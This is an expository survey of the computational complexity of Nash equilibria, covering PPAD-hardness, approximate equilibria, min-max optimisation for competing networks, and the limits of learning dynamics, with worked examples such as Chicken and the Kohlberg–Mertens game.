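Letcher's hardest examples have no pure-strategy equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that a game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the remaining problem is to find one. Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the input, which here is the table of payoffs. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, and P is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is in P. A polynomial-time algorithm for games in general could also be used to solve End-of-the-Line, a problem for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm in over thirty years.

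### End-of-the-Line

End-of-the-Line concerns a graph with 2ⁿ nodes, each named by a string of n bits. The graph is too big to write down, so the input is two small circuits, S and P, which calculate a node's successor and predecessor from its name. An arrow runs from u to v when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The node named 00…0 starts a line, and the task is to find any other node where a line starts or ends.

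Such a node must exist. The line from 00…0 can't return to a node it has already visited, because that node would then have one incoming arrow too many. Since the number of nodes is finite, the line must end. But following it to its end may take almost 2ⁿ steps. With 100-bit names, a computer taking a billion steps per second could need 40 trillion years.

Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 as the class of problems that translate into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line translates into it, so a fast algorithm for it would quickly solve every problem in PPAD. A PPAD-complete problem is both PPAD-hard and in PPAD. The better-known theory of NP-hardness is of little help here because its standard techniques do not apply to problems that always have a solution (Rubinstein, 2017, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash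 Equilibria*).

Nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms, but cryptography provides some evidence that they do. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) shows that a fast algorithm for every PPAD problem would disprove at least one of two assumptions that cryptographers use. One is that linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve, and the other is that repeated squaring has no shortcut.

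### Players as logic gates

In two-player games, the Lemke-Howson algorithm of 1964 follows a path of strategy pairs to an exact equilibrium. The path can be exponentially long, and its structure places the problem of finding an equilibrium in these games in the complexity class PPAD.

Theorists prove that the problem is also PPAD-hard by building games that imitate circuits. Suppose players u, v and w each choose 0 or 1. Player w earns ½ for choosing 1, and earns the number of 1s that u and v chose for choosing 0. So w does best to choose 1 if u and v both choose 0, and to choose 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, w's choice is therefore the logical NOR of u's and v's choices. The payoffs of u and v need not depend on w, so information flows in one direction, as it does in a circuit.

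Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou used constructions of this kind to prove PPAD-completeness for games with four or more players, and Chen, Deng and Teng proved it for two-player games. The first proof covers ε-equilibria when ε is exponentially small, according to Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). Chen, Deng and Teng extended this to values of ε that shrink only polynomially as the game grows. So unless P = PPAD, no algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε.

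### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A fixed ε is a different matter. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In a two-player game, three steps are enough to find a ½-equilibrium:

1. Player 1 picks any action a.
2. Player 2 picks a best reply b to a, and keeps it.
3. Player 1 picks a best reply c to b, and plays a and c half the time each.

Each player's action is a best reply half the time, so neither can gain more than ½ by switching.

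More elaborate polynomial-time algorithms lowered this figure to 0.3393 in 2008 and to 1/3 in 2023. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. That is still a poor approximation, since a player may be able to gain nearly a third of the range of payoffs by changing strategy.

An algorithm that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta published in 2003 finds an ε-equilibrium for any fixed ε. If a player draws a random sample of about log(n)/ε² actions from an equilibrium mix and plays each draw equally often, the opponent's payoffs barely change. The equilibrium isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries every possible sample, which takes time of about n^(log n/ε²). This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. It is still impractical for large games. With 1,000 actions,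 an ε of 0.1 and constants ignored, the number of possible samples for each player has nearly 500 digits.

Rubinstein proved that for some fixed ε, no algorithm for two-player games can be much faster than this if the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD" holds. The hypothesis states that solving End-of-the-Line with circuits of size n takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where the tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by logarithmic factors. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the bound to values of ε that shrink as the game grows, and finds that the dependence on 1/ε² is also essentially unavoidable.

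Golowich's proof also assumes the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. In the version given in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), the conjecture is that finding approximately correct values for a certain kind of circuit remains PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may be wrong. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture's original form, but the Hylland-Zeckhauser paper still treats it as an assumption. If the proof is correct, Golowich's bound depends only on the hypothesis about PPAD.

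Adding players makes approximation harder. For k players, a simple polynomial-time method guarantees a (1 − 1/k)-equilibrium, which becomes almost meaningless as k grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can avoid this weakness if the hypothesis about PPAD holds. Under that hypothesis, for any fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is some number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. This remains true even if the solution is allowed to leave a fixed fraction of the players able to gain more than ε by changing strategy.

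### Why two-player zero-sum games escape

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 can plan for the worst case without knowing player 2's strategy. Let Aᵢⱼ be player 1's winnings when player 1 chooses action i and player 2 chooses j. Player 1 looks for probabilities xᵢ and a number v that

maximise v, subject to Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ ≥ 0

This is a linear program because no unknown multiplies another. Algorithms can solve linear programs exactly in polynomial time. The three inequalities that gave the 40/40/20 mix for rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes are a small example. Player 2 solves the program with the roles reversed, and the minimax theorem guarantees that both programs give the same v.

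In a general-sum game, each player's strategy must be a best reply to the other's mixed strategy. The conditions for this multiply one player's unknown probabilities by the other's, so they are not linear. In a zero-sum game, these products cancel when the two players' conditions are added together.

The zero-sum property doesn't make equilibria easier to find when there are three players. Any two-player general-sum game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who has only one action and whose payoff makes the total zero. The new game has the same equilibria as the original, so finding them is just as hard.

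### One non-convex loss and two

With non-convex losses, even a local Nash equilibrium may not exist, so theorists study a weaker goal, the ε-stationary point. Suppose that each player controls d numbers between 0 and 1, and that player 1 minimises a smooth function f(x, y) while player 2 maximises it. At an ε-stationary point, neither player can gain more than ε from any move within these limits, as estimated from that player's gradient. A player may even be at its worst choice there, if its gradient is zero. A stationary point always exists, because a gradient step that stops at the boundary is a continuous map from the box of possible parameters to itself, and Brouwer's theorem says that such a map has a fixed point.

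For a single loss f, gradient descent quickly finds a point with a small gradient. By the earlier bound for gradient descent, a step of size 1/K lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/2K. A loss that lies between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1 in total, so the gradient must drop to length ε within 2K/ε² steps. For K = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is at most 20,000 steps, regardless of the number of parameters. If the parameters are constrained, the bound still grows as 1/ε².

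With two players, the argument fails because f need not fall. In 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding an ε-stationary point of a min-max problem is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-hard if a joint constraint limits which pairs (x, y) the players may choose. The constraint keeps x close to y. To see why this makes the problem hard, let F be a function that assigns a direction to every point in the box, and suppose it is PPAD-hard to find a point from which no permitted move goes along F. Let player 1 maximise F(x) · (x − y) and player 2 minimise it. Player 2's gradient step goes in the direction F(x), and player 1's goes in the same direction apart from a term proportional to x − y. That term is negligible when x is close to y, so both players stop only at a solution to the hard problem.

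Two neural networks have no such constraint, since each can take any parameters regardless of the other's. The 2021 hardness result also depended on the constraint. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2021 proof works even when f is concave in player 2's parameters. That case takes only polynomial time if the players choose independently.

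### Why imitation fails in zero-sum games

Recent hardness proofs for general-sum games often make one player imitate the other. Let F be a function whose fixed points are hard to find. Player 1 minimises ‖x − F(y)‖² and player 2 minimises ‖y − x‖². At an equilibrium, y = x and x = F(y), so x is a fixed point of F. This construction doesn't carry over directly to zero-sum games, where player 1 gains whatever player 2 loses. If player 2 did better by moving closer to x, player 1 would do better by moving away, as in the earlier game with f(x, y) = (x − y)².

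In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found a way round this and proved PPAD-hardness for players who choose independently. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem in which every node of a circuit must take the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". The circuit may contain loops and has two kinds of gate:

- A NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1.
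- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. It must copy a 0 or 1 to both outputs. If its input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

For example, suppose a PURIFY gate takes u as input and outputs v and w, and a NOR gate takes v and w as inputs and outputs u. If u were 0, v and w would both be 0, and the NOR gate would require u to be 1. Setting u to 1 leads to a similar contradiction. So u must be undetermined, with one of v and w at 0 and the other undetermined. In a large circuit, finding a consistent assignment is as hard as End-of-the-Line.

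Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each node a group of variables for each player. The node's value is 1 if the two groups are far apart and 0 if they are close, so x and y don't have to match everywhere in a solution. The function f must then make every gate work, which raises two difficulties.

One difficulty is feedback from later gates. In the general-sum example, the gradients for u and v could leave out the gate that used them as inputs. In a zero-sum game, both players' gradients come from the same f, so each node's gradient includes an unwanted term Δ from the gates that use it. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make n copies of the node's variables and add Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² to f for the ith copy, with the Mᵢ evenly spaced from a large negative value to a large positive one. In the gradients, Δ now appears only in the sum Δ + Mᵢ, which is close to zero for some of the copies. This works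 because Δ grows no faster than log n, while the range of the Mᵢ grows in proportion to n.

The other difficulty is that a gate whose output should be 1 has to make the players' strategies, x and y, differ, but a fixed-point argument shows that any suitable function also has an equilibrium where x equals y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not remove these unwanted equilibria, so they made them hard to find. Each contains the solution to a second PPAD-hard problem, a linear variational inequality. A stationary point of f therefore solves either the circuit or the variational inequality, and either solution yields a solution to End-of-the-Line.

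The theorem rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless P = PPAD. Finding a stationary point of a single loss belongs to a smaller class, CLS, whose problems have both a fixed point and a measure of progress. Bernasconi and Castiglioni interpret gradient descent-ascent as a pure fixed-point problem, with no such measure. Their interpretation agrees with Letcher's result about measures of progress, which came from studying training rules rather than running times.

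### A lower bound without assumptions

The February 2026 theorem implies hardness only if P ≠ PPAD. In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a bound that needs no such assumption. It limits the number of queries, each of which gives the algorithm the value and gradient of f at a point it chooses. Any algorithm that finds ε-stationary points for all smooth functions needs a number of queries exponential in d, even when ε shrinks only as a power of 1/d. The number remains exponential if the algorithm can do unlimited computation between queries and if each query also returns higher derivatives up to any fixed order.

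The proof of this bound adds an "oracle gate" to Pure-Circuit. The gate's output comes from a function that the algorithm can examine only by querying it. An older theorem shows that finding a fixed point of an unknown function in d dimensions takes exponentially many queries, and the oracle gate extends this lower bound to min-max problems.

| Problem | Queries to find an ε-stationary point |
|---|---|
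| Convex-concave | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| One non-convex loss | Order of 1/ε² |
| Non-convex for player 1, concave for player 2 | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Non-convex for player 1, non-concave for player 2 | Exponential in d, for ε polynomially small |

### Simple functions and small dimensions

Two groups independently showed in June 2026 that the problem is hard even without the complex functions used in these proofs, which contain whole circuits. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic polynomials with no squared terms, in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Such a polynomial is linear in each variable separately, but a product such as x₁x₂ is not convex in the two variables together. The problem is easy for linear functions, so two is the lowest degree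 at which it could be hard.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, reached the same conclusion for quadratic polynomials and applied it to games between teams. Members of a team share a payoff but randomise separately:

| Teams | Finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time, exact |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete, for exponentially small ε |
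| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete, for polynomially small ε |

Researchers had already found that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in games between two teams of two players. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that PPAD-hardness explains these failures.

The proofs for quadratic polynomials need many variables. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied smooth functions where each player controls a single number. Checking a fine enough grid solves this problem with a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε, so they asked whether an algorithm could solve it with a number polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of digits of accuracy. They proved the problem is CLS-hard and that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, which is about a million for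 an accuracy of 10⁻¹², ignoring constants. With one player and one number, repeatedly halving the interval according to the sign of the slope would take about 40 queries.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn) for some positive c. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). Even with a trillion variables, the exponent falls by only about 16 per cent, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants.

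The refutation does not affect the PPAD-hardness results, which assume only that P and PPAD differ, or the query bounds for min-max problems, which need no unproven assumption. It does affect a bound on the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014), in *Approximating the Best Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for this task would solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n time. That would have contradicted the hypothesis, but since the hypothesis is false, their result no longer rules out such an algorithm. Fortnow notes that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, and a 2^√n-time algorithm for 3-SAT would still be far faster than the new one.

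A weaker assumption may therefore be enough. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any positive δ. Many older bounds still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent, including some whose translations from 3-SAT take more than polynomial time. Their table of examples does not include equilibria, but their theorem appears to cover the translation used by Braverman and colleagues. If so, finding the best approximate equilibrium in a game of size N would still take more than N^((log N)^(1−δ)) time for every positive δ, which rules out polynomial time. This is an inference from the two papers, not a published result.

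Rubinstein's bound depends on the separate hypothesis about PPAD. Deng and colleagues re-examined that hypothesis and concluded that the new algorithms do not directly contradict it, because it already allows for logarithmic savings in the exponent. But an End-of-the-Line problem can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to the number of gates, so the new algorithm speeds up End-of-the-Line too. A version of the hypothesis that measured size in gates and did not allow for logarithmic savings would therefore be false, and a 3-SAT algorithm running in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute the hypothesis as it stands. Rubinstein's bound still stands, but it needs a stronger assumption than the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

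### What worst-case bounds leave open

Rubinstein argues that if a specially designed central algorithm can't find an equilibrium, self-interested players are even less likely to reach one on their own, which casts doubt on equilibrium as a description of behaviour. Some researchers conjecture that an easily computed learning rule that always converged to equilibrium would make every PPAD problem easy to solve.

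However, these theorems show only that every fast algorithm fails on some games, and those games may be unusual. Similarly, the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, takes exponential time on specially built problems but has solved practical ones quickly for decades.

The hard min-max problems also involve very fine precision and very large sizes. In the proof by Bernasconi and Castiglioni, ε is below 10⁻⁴² even for the smallest circuit, much finer than the precision of ordinary network training. The query bound is exponential in a power of d, and the sizes given in its proof imply that this power is about 1/36. For a network with a trillion parameters, d^(1/36) is only about 2, so the proof as written gives no useful minimum number of queries for any existing network. A more careful proof might give a much larger minimum.

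It is also unknown whether a fixed accuracy ε is hard to reach. Bernasconi and colleagues note that their result does not exclude an algorithm that makes d^O(1/ε) queries, which would be polynomial in d when ε is fixed. For quadratic functions of mixed strategies, the sampling method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta gives a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

Extra structure can remove the difficulty, as it does in monotone games. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a method that needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, the same as for a single loss, without assuming the PL or Minty conditions. When the parameters are unbounded, the method works if player 2's own curvature stays away from zero in every direction near the points where player 2's gradient is zero, and if a further condition keeps the search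 in a bounded region. The curvature may have either sign, so the method can stop at a point where player 2's choice is its worst.

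## What learning dynamics can and cannot converge to

Hardness results limit how fast players can find an equilibrium, but with unlimited time a learning rule might still lead to one in every game. One such rule computes an equilibrium in advance and moves every player straight towards it. This requires knowing everyone's payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) asked whether players can reach an equilibrium without that knowledge.

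### Uncoupled dynamics

Let x be the players' current mixed strategies and uᵢ be player i's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell call a rule "uncoupled" if each player's movement depends only on x and on that player's own payoffs:

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x, uᵢ)

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's updates can depend on what the other players do but not on their payoffs. Gradient descent on one's own loss and the continuous version of multiplicative weights are both uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. They did not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

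One of their examples has three players in a circle, who each choose A or B and want to differ from the next player. Player i earns aᵢ for choosing A when the next player chooses B, 1 for choosing B when the next player chooses A, and nothing for a match. If every aᵢ is 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose A half the time. If a₃ rises to 1.1, player 3 is willing to mix only when player 1 chooses A with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. A change in player 3's payoffs has therefore moved player 1's equilibrium strategy, while players 2 and 3 stay at ½. The proof uses this as follows:

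1. In the game with a₃ = 1.1, a convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest when the three probabilities are 0.524, ½ and ½.
2. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at that point in the original game.
3. The same holds for every a₃ close to 1. In the original game, then, player 1 does not move back towards ½ when the other two are at ½.
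4. The argument applies to each player, so the matrix of derivatives of the players' movements has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues add up to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result assumes a smooth, deterministic learning rule that depends only on the current strategies. It also requires the eigenvalues of the rule's Jacobian at the equilibrium to have negative real parts for the rule to count as convergent. The result holds even if payoffs vary only within an arbitrarily small range around the original game. It does not apply to zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's, so it is consistent with the methods that converge in those games.

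A designer who controls every network can also use coupled rules, such as consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment, which update each player's parameters using derivatives of the other player's loss.

### Random search

Uncoupled players can do better if they choose new strategies at random. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, describe a rule that a player can follow without even knowing that there is an opponent:

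- The player uses one mixed strategy for a "day" of many rounds.
- In a small, random share of rounds, the player ignores that strategy and tries an action chosen uniformly at random.
- At the end of the day, the player compares the average payoff of each action in these trials with the average payoff in the ordinary rounds.
- If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random from a fine grid. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

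Near an equilibrium, no action looks much better than the current strategy, so the players rarely change strategy. Far from equilibrium, at least one player changes on more than half of days. The players therefore reach an approximate equilibrium by chance and stay there for much longer than the search took. Foster and Young prove that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, with suitable settings, play is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time.

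With two actions per player, a tolerance of 0.1 and trials in 1.25 per cent of rounds, the proof shows that a day of 32 million rounds is long enough. Shorter days might work, but the search would still be slow. If ten players with two actions each must all guess a probability to within 0.05, a uniformly random guess succeeds about once in ten billion tries.

In *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, Germano and Lugosi modified regret testing so that satisfied players also change strategy occasionally and the settings tighten over time. In almost all games, with any number of players, the strategies then converge to a single Nash equilibrium with probability 1. However, players must remember ever longer stretches of play, and the time needed to come close to equilibrium grows at least exponentially with the number of players and actions. Hart and Mas-Colell show in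 *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that random experiments and a memory of two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium in games that have one.

For some fixed ε, any uncoupled learning rule needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in the worst case, even if each player has only two actions. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) shows this by treating the players' moves as messages. Each player initially knows only its own payoffs and reveals one action per round, which takes about log N bits if it has N actions. A lower bound on the bits needed to find an equilibrium therefore gives a lower bound on rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound also applies to randomised rules. It needs no assumption about P and PPAD, because it allows unlimited computation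 between rounds.

For two players, their bound is a small power of N. Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, raised it to nearly N² bits, almost as many as one player would need to send the other its whole payoff table. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that two-player zero-sum games are much easier because a smoothed form of fictitious play converges quickly in them.

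### An impossibility theorem for coupled rules

The theorem in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) covers every continuous, deterministic rule that computes players' next strategies from their current ones and stays put at Nash equilibria. In some games, no such rule converges to the equilibria, even if players know everything about the game.

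Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues base their definition of convergence on "chain recurrent" points. A point is chain recurrent if players who start there and follow the rule can return with the help of occasional jumps, however small the limit on the size of the jumps. Points on a cycle are chain recurrent because players return to them without any jumps. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the work, compares the jumps to a computer's rounding errors manipulated by an adversary. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that play under any such rule converges to the chain recurrent points, and that some continuous measure of progress falls at all other points. Milionis and colleagues therefore call a rule Nash convergent if a measure of progress falls at every point that is not an equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

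The counterexample is a two-player game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had published in 1986. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. At (1, 1), player 2 can shift probability from action 1 to action 3 without loss, and every mixture along the way is an equilibrium. At (1, 3), player 1 can then shift from action 1 to action 2. Four more shifts lead through (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1) back to (1, 1), so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

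A Nash convergent rule would continuously move the set of all mixed strategies into a thin tube around the loop of equilibria. This is impossible because the tube has a hole, the full set has none, and continuous motion can't create one. In the same way, a rubber disc can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

The definition of convergence requires more than every path ending in the target set. Suppose every interior point of a disc moves straight up until it reaches the rim, and every rim point stays still. Every path ends on the rim, but the rule does not meet the definition. Any measure of progress would have to fall along the path from the bottom of the disc to the top, yet have the same value at both points because the rim is connected. In terms of chain recurrence, a tiny jump inwards from the bottom leads up to the top, and tiny jumps along the rim lead back to the bottom.

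The game is also degenerate, meaning that its payoffs contain exact ties that almost any small change would break. Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to ε-equilibria, where it holds for a range of payoffs around the original game. The earlier version gives values of ε up to at least 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. But the extension requires the rule to stop at every ε-equilibrium, so it excludes rules that pass through a rough equilibrium on the way to a better one. The theorem does not cover random rules such as regret testing.

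### Convergent rules that are hard to compute

Non-degenerate games have finitely many equilibria, and a Nash convergent rule does exist for them, which sends every player straight to one chosen equilibrium. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) therefore look for a computational obstacle. They call a rule "locally tractable" if players can compute each step in polynomial time, even if reaching the equilibrium takes exponentially many steps.

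The straight-line rule fails this test unless P = PPAD. A single step from any point determines a line that contains an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. In a two-player game, each point on the line is given by a value of one number, λ, so the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in λ that an algorithm can solve by sorting their roots.

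The second family of rules uses all the equilibria. Each rule divides the strategies into parallel slabs separated by flat walls and assigns one equilibrium to each slab and each wall. Players move towards the equilibrium assigned to their region, and the direction changes gradually near the walls to keep the rule continuous. If the game has only one equilibrium, every step points directly at it. If it has several, a step from a random point almost never points exactly at any of them. One step is therefore enough to tell whether the equilibrium is unique. Deciding this is NP-hard, so a locally tractable rule of this kind would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP.

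Biggar and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if players could compute both a convergent rule and its measure of progress in polynomial time at each point, then PPAD would equal the smaller class CLS. Their conjecture does not require a measure of progress. It states that if a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium exists for every game, then P = PPAD.

A proof of the conjecture would have to show why even an exponentially slow rule helps to solve a problem quickly. Biggar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a contest. Alice claims to have a convergent rule, and Bob may ask for its step at polynomially many points before he names an approximate equilibrium. Alice answers with tiny steps of a standard rule that Bob could have computed himself, so he learns nothing from them. Afterwards she describes a rule that gives those answers in tiny balls around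 Bob's points and jumps straight to an equilibrium everywhere else. This rule converges and is consistent with all her answers. If P ≠ PPAD, Alice can always win. A proof therefore probably can't treat the rule as a black box, although all proofs of this kind so far have done so.

### What no-regret players reach

Learning does reach a weaker goal in every game with finitely many actions. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions (a, b) from a joint distribution μ and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always take one fixed action. For player 1, with payoff u₁, this means

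E[u₁(a, b)] ≥ E[u₁(a′, b)] for every a′

It is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain even after hearing the recommendation:

Σ_b μ(a, b) [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0 for every a and a′

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the two players' recommendations are independent. Without the independence requirement, all the conditions are linear in the joint distribution μ, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

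In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Swerve | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each dares with probability 1/3, they crash one time in nine, and each earns 4.67 on average. A mediator could instead choose "both swerve" half the time and each of the two unequal outcomes a quarter of the time, telling each driver only their own action. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and earns 7 by daring instead of 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so both actions are worth 4.67. Neither driver gains by disobeying. They never crash, and each earns 5.25 on average, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

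With two actions per player, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same, but with a third action they can differ. Suppose drivers can also make a "late swerve", which works like swerving but lowers the payoff of the driver who uses it by 0.1. The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers swerve late, the first dares and the second swerves late, or the reverse. Each driver averages 4.93, while always daring or always swerving would earn 4.67, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though late swerving is always worse than swerving. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver told to swerve late would gain 0.1 by swerving normally.

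The record of learning players' joint play takes the place of a mediator. If every player has no regret, meaning that no fixed action would have done better against that record, the distribution of past action pairs approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. When each player has 1,000 actions, multiplicative weights needs a few hundred rounds to bring the possible gain from switching to a fixed action below a tenth of the payoff range.

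No-swap-regret players approach the set of correlated equilibria in the same way. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a player from ordinary no-regret algorithms, one for each action. The algorithm for action a suggests what to play in place of a. In each round, the player finds a mix of actions that these substitutions leave unchanged, plays it, and assigns each algorithm a share of the loss equal to its action's probability.

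According to Göös and Rubinstein, two players with N actions each must exchange nearly N² bits to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, while N log N bits are enough for a correlated equilibrium and a power of log N for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which coordination must be present either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

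### Goals for non-concave games

For neural networks, even having no regret is hard to guarantee, since finding the best fixed network in hindsight is a non-convex problem. A Φ-equilibrium makes the goal easier by limiting the changes that players may consider. Let Φ be a set of functions φ, each of which changes one player's parameters. A distribution over joint parameter settings is a Φ-equilibrium if, for every player i and every φ in Φ,

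E[Lᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[Lᵢ(φ(θᵢ), θ₋ᵢ)]

A Φ-equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium if Φ contains only the functions that always return one fixed strategy, and a correlated equilibrium if Φ contains every function.

A tractable choice is to let a player move a small fraction δ of the way towards any fixed point. Suppose that each player's parameters lie in a convex set of diameter D, its gradients are no longer than G, and its own gradient changes by at most Kr when its parameters move by r. If every player takes T suitably sized gradient steps, stopping at the boundary, then the average gain from any such move is at most

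δDG/√T + Kδ²D²/2

If D, G and K are all 1, δ is 0.01 and there are 10,000 steps, this bound is 0.00015, whereas a move of size δ could gain up to about 0.01 at a single point. The first term comes from the standard regret bound for gradient descent, which requires only the gradients, and the second comes from the curvature of the loss.

Expected variational inequalities express a similar idea directly in terms of the simultaneous gradient ξ. A stationary point θ* satisfies ξ(θ*) · (θ′ − θ*) ≥ 0 for every permitted θ′. The expected version asks for a distribution over θ such that

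E[ξ(θ) · (φ(θ) − θ)] ≥ 0 for every φ in Φ

Training that never settles can satisfy this condition. In continuous time, the left side for a fixed target θ′ is the average rate of change of ½‖θ − θ′‖². That average goes to zero on any bounded path. The players in Letcher's zero-sum game circle forever, so their positions over a long run meet the condition for every fixed target.

The condition is also weak, since even a strict maximum meets it, because the gradient there is zero. A larger Φ excludes more bad outcomes but can bring back the old difficulty. For example, if Φ includes the gradient step φ(θ) = θ − ηξ(θ), the left side is −η times the average of ‖ξ‖², so every point in the distribution must be a critical point.

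### The limit of learning as the solution

Another proposal defines the solution of a game as whatever the learning rule leads to. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, suggested using the chain recurrent points. Biggar and colleagues now suggest using the attractors of the replicator dynamic, the continuous version of multiplicative weights. The "meaning" of a game would be a function that takes a distribution over starting strategies and returns a distribution over these attractors. They conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can list the attractors of any game and find the one that a given starting point leads to.

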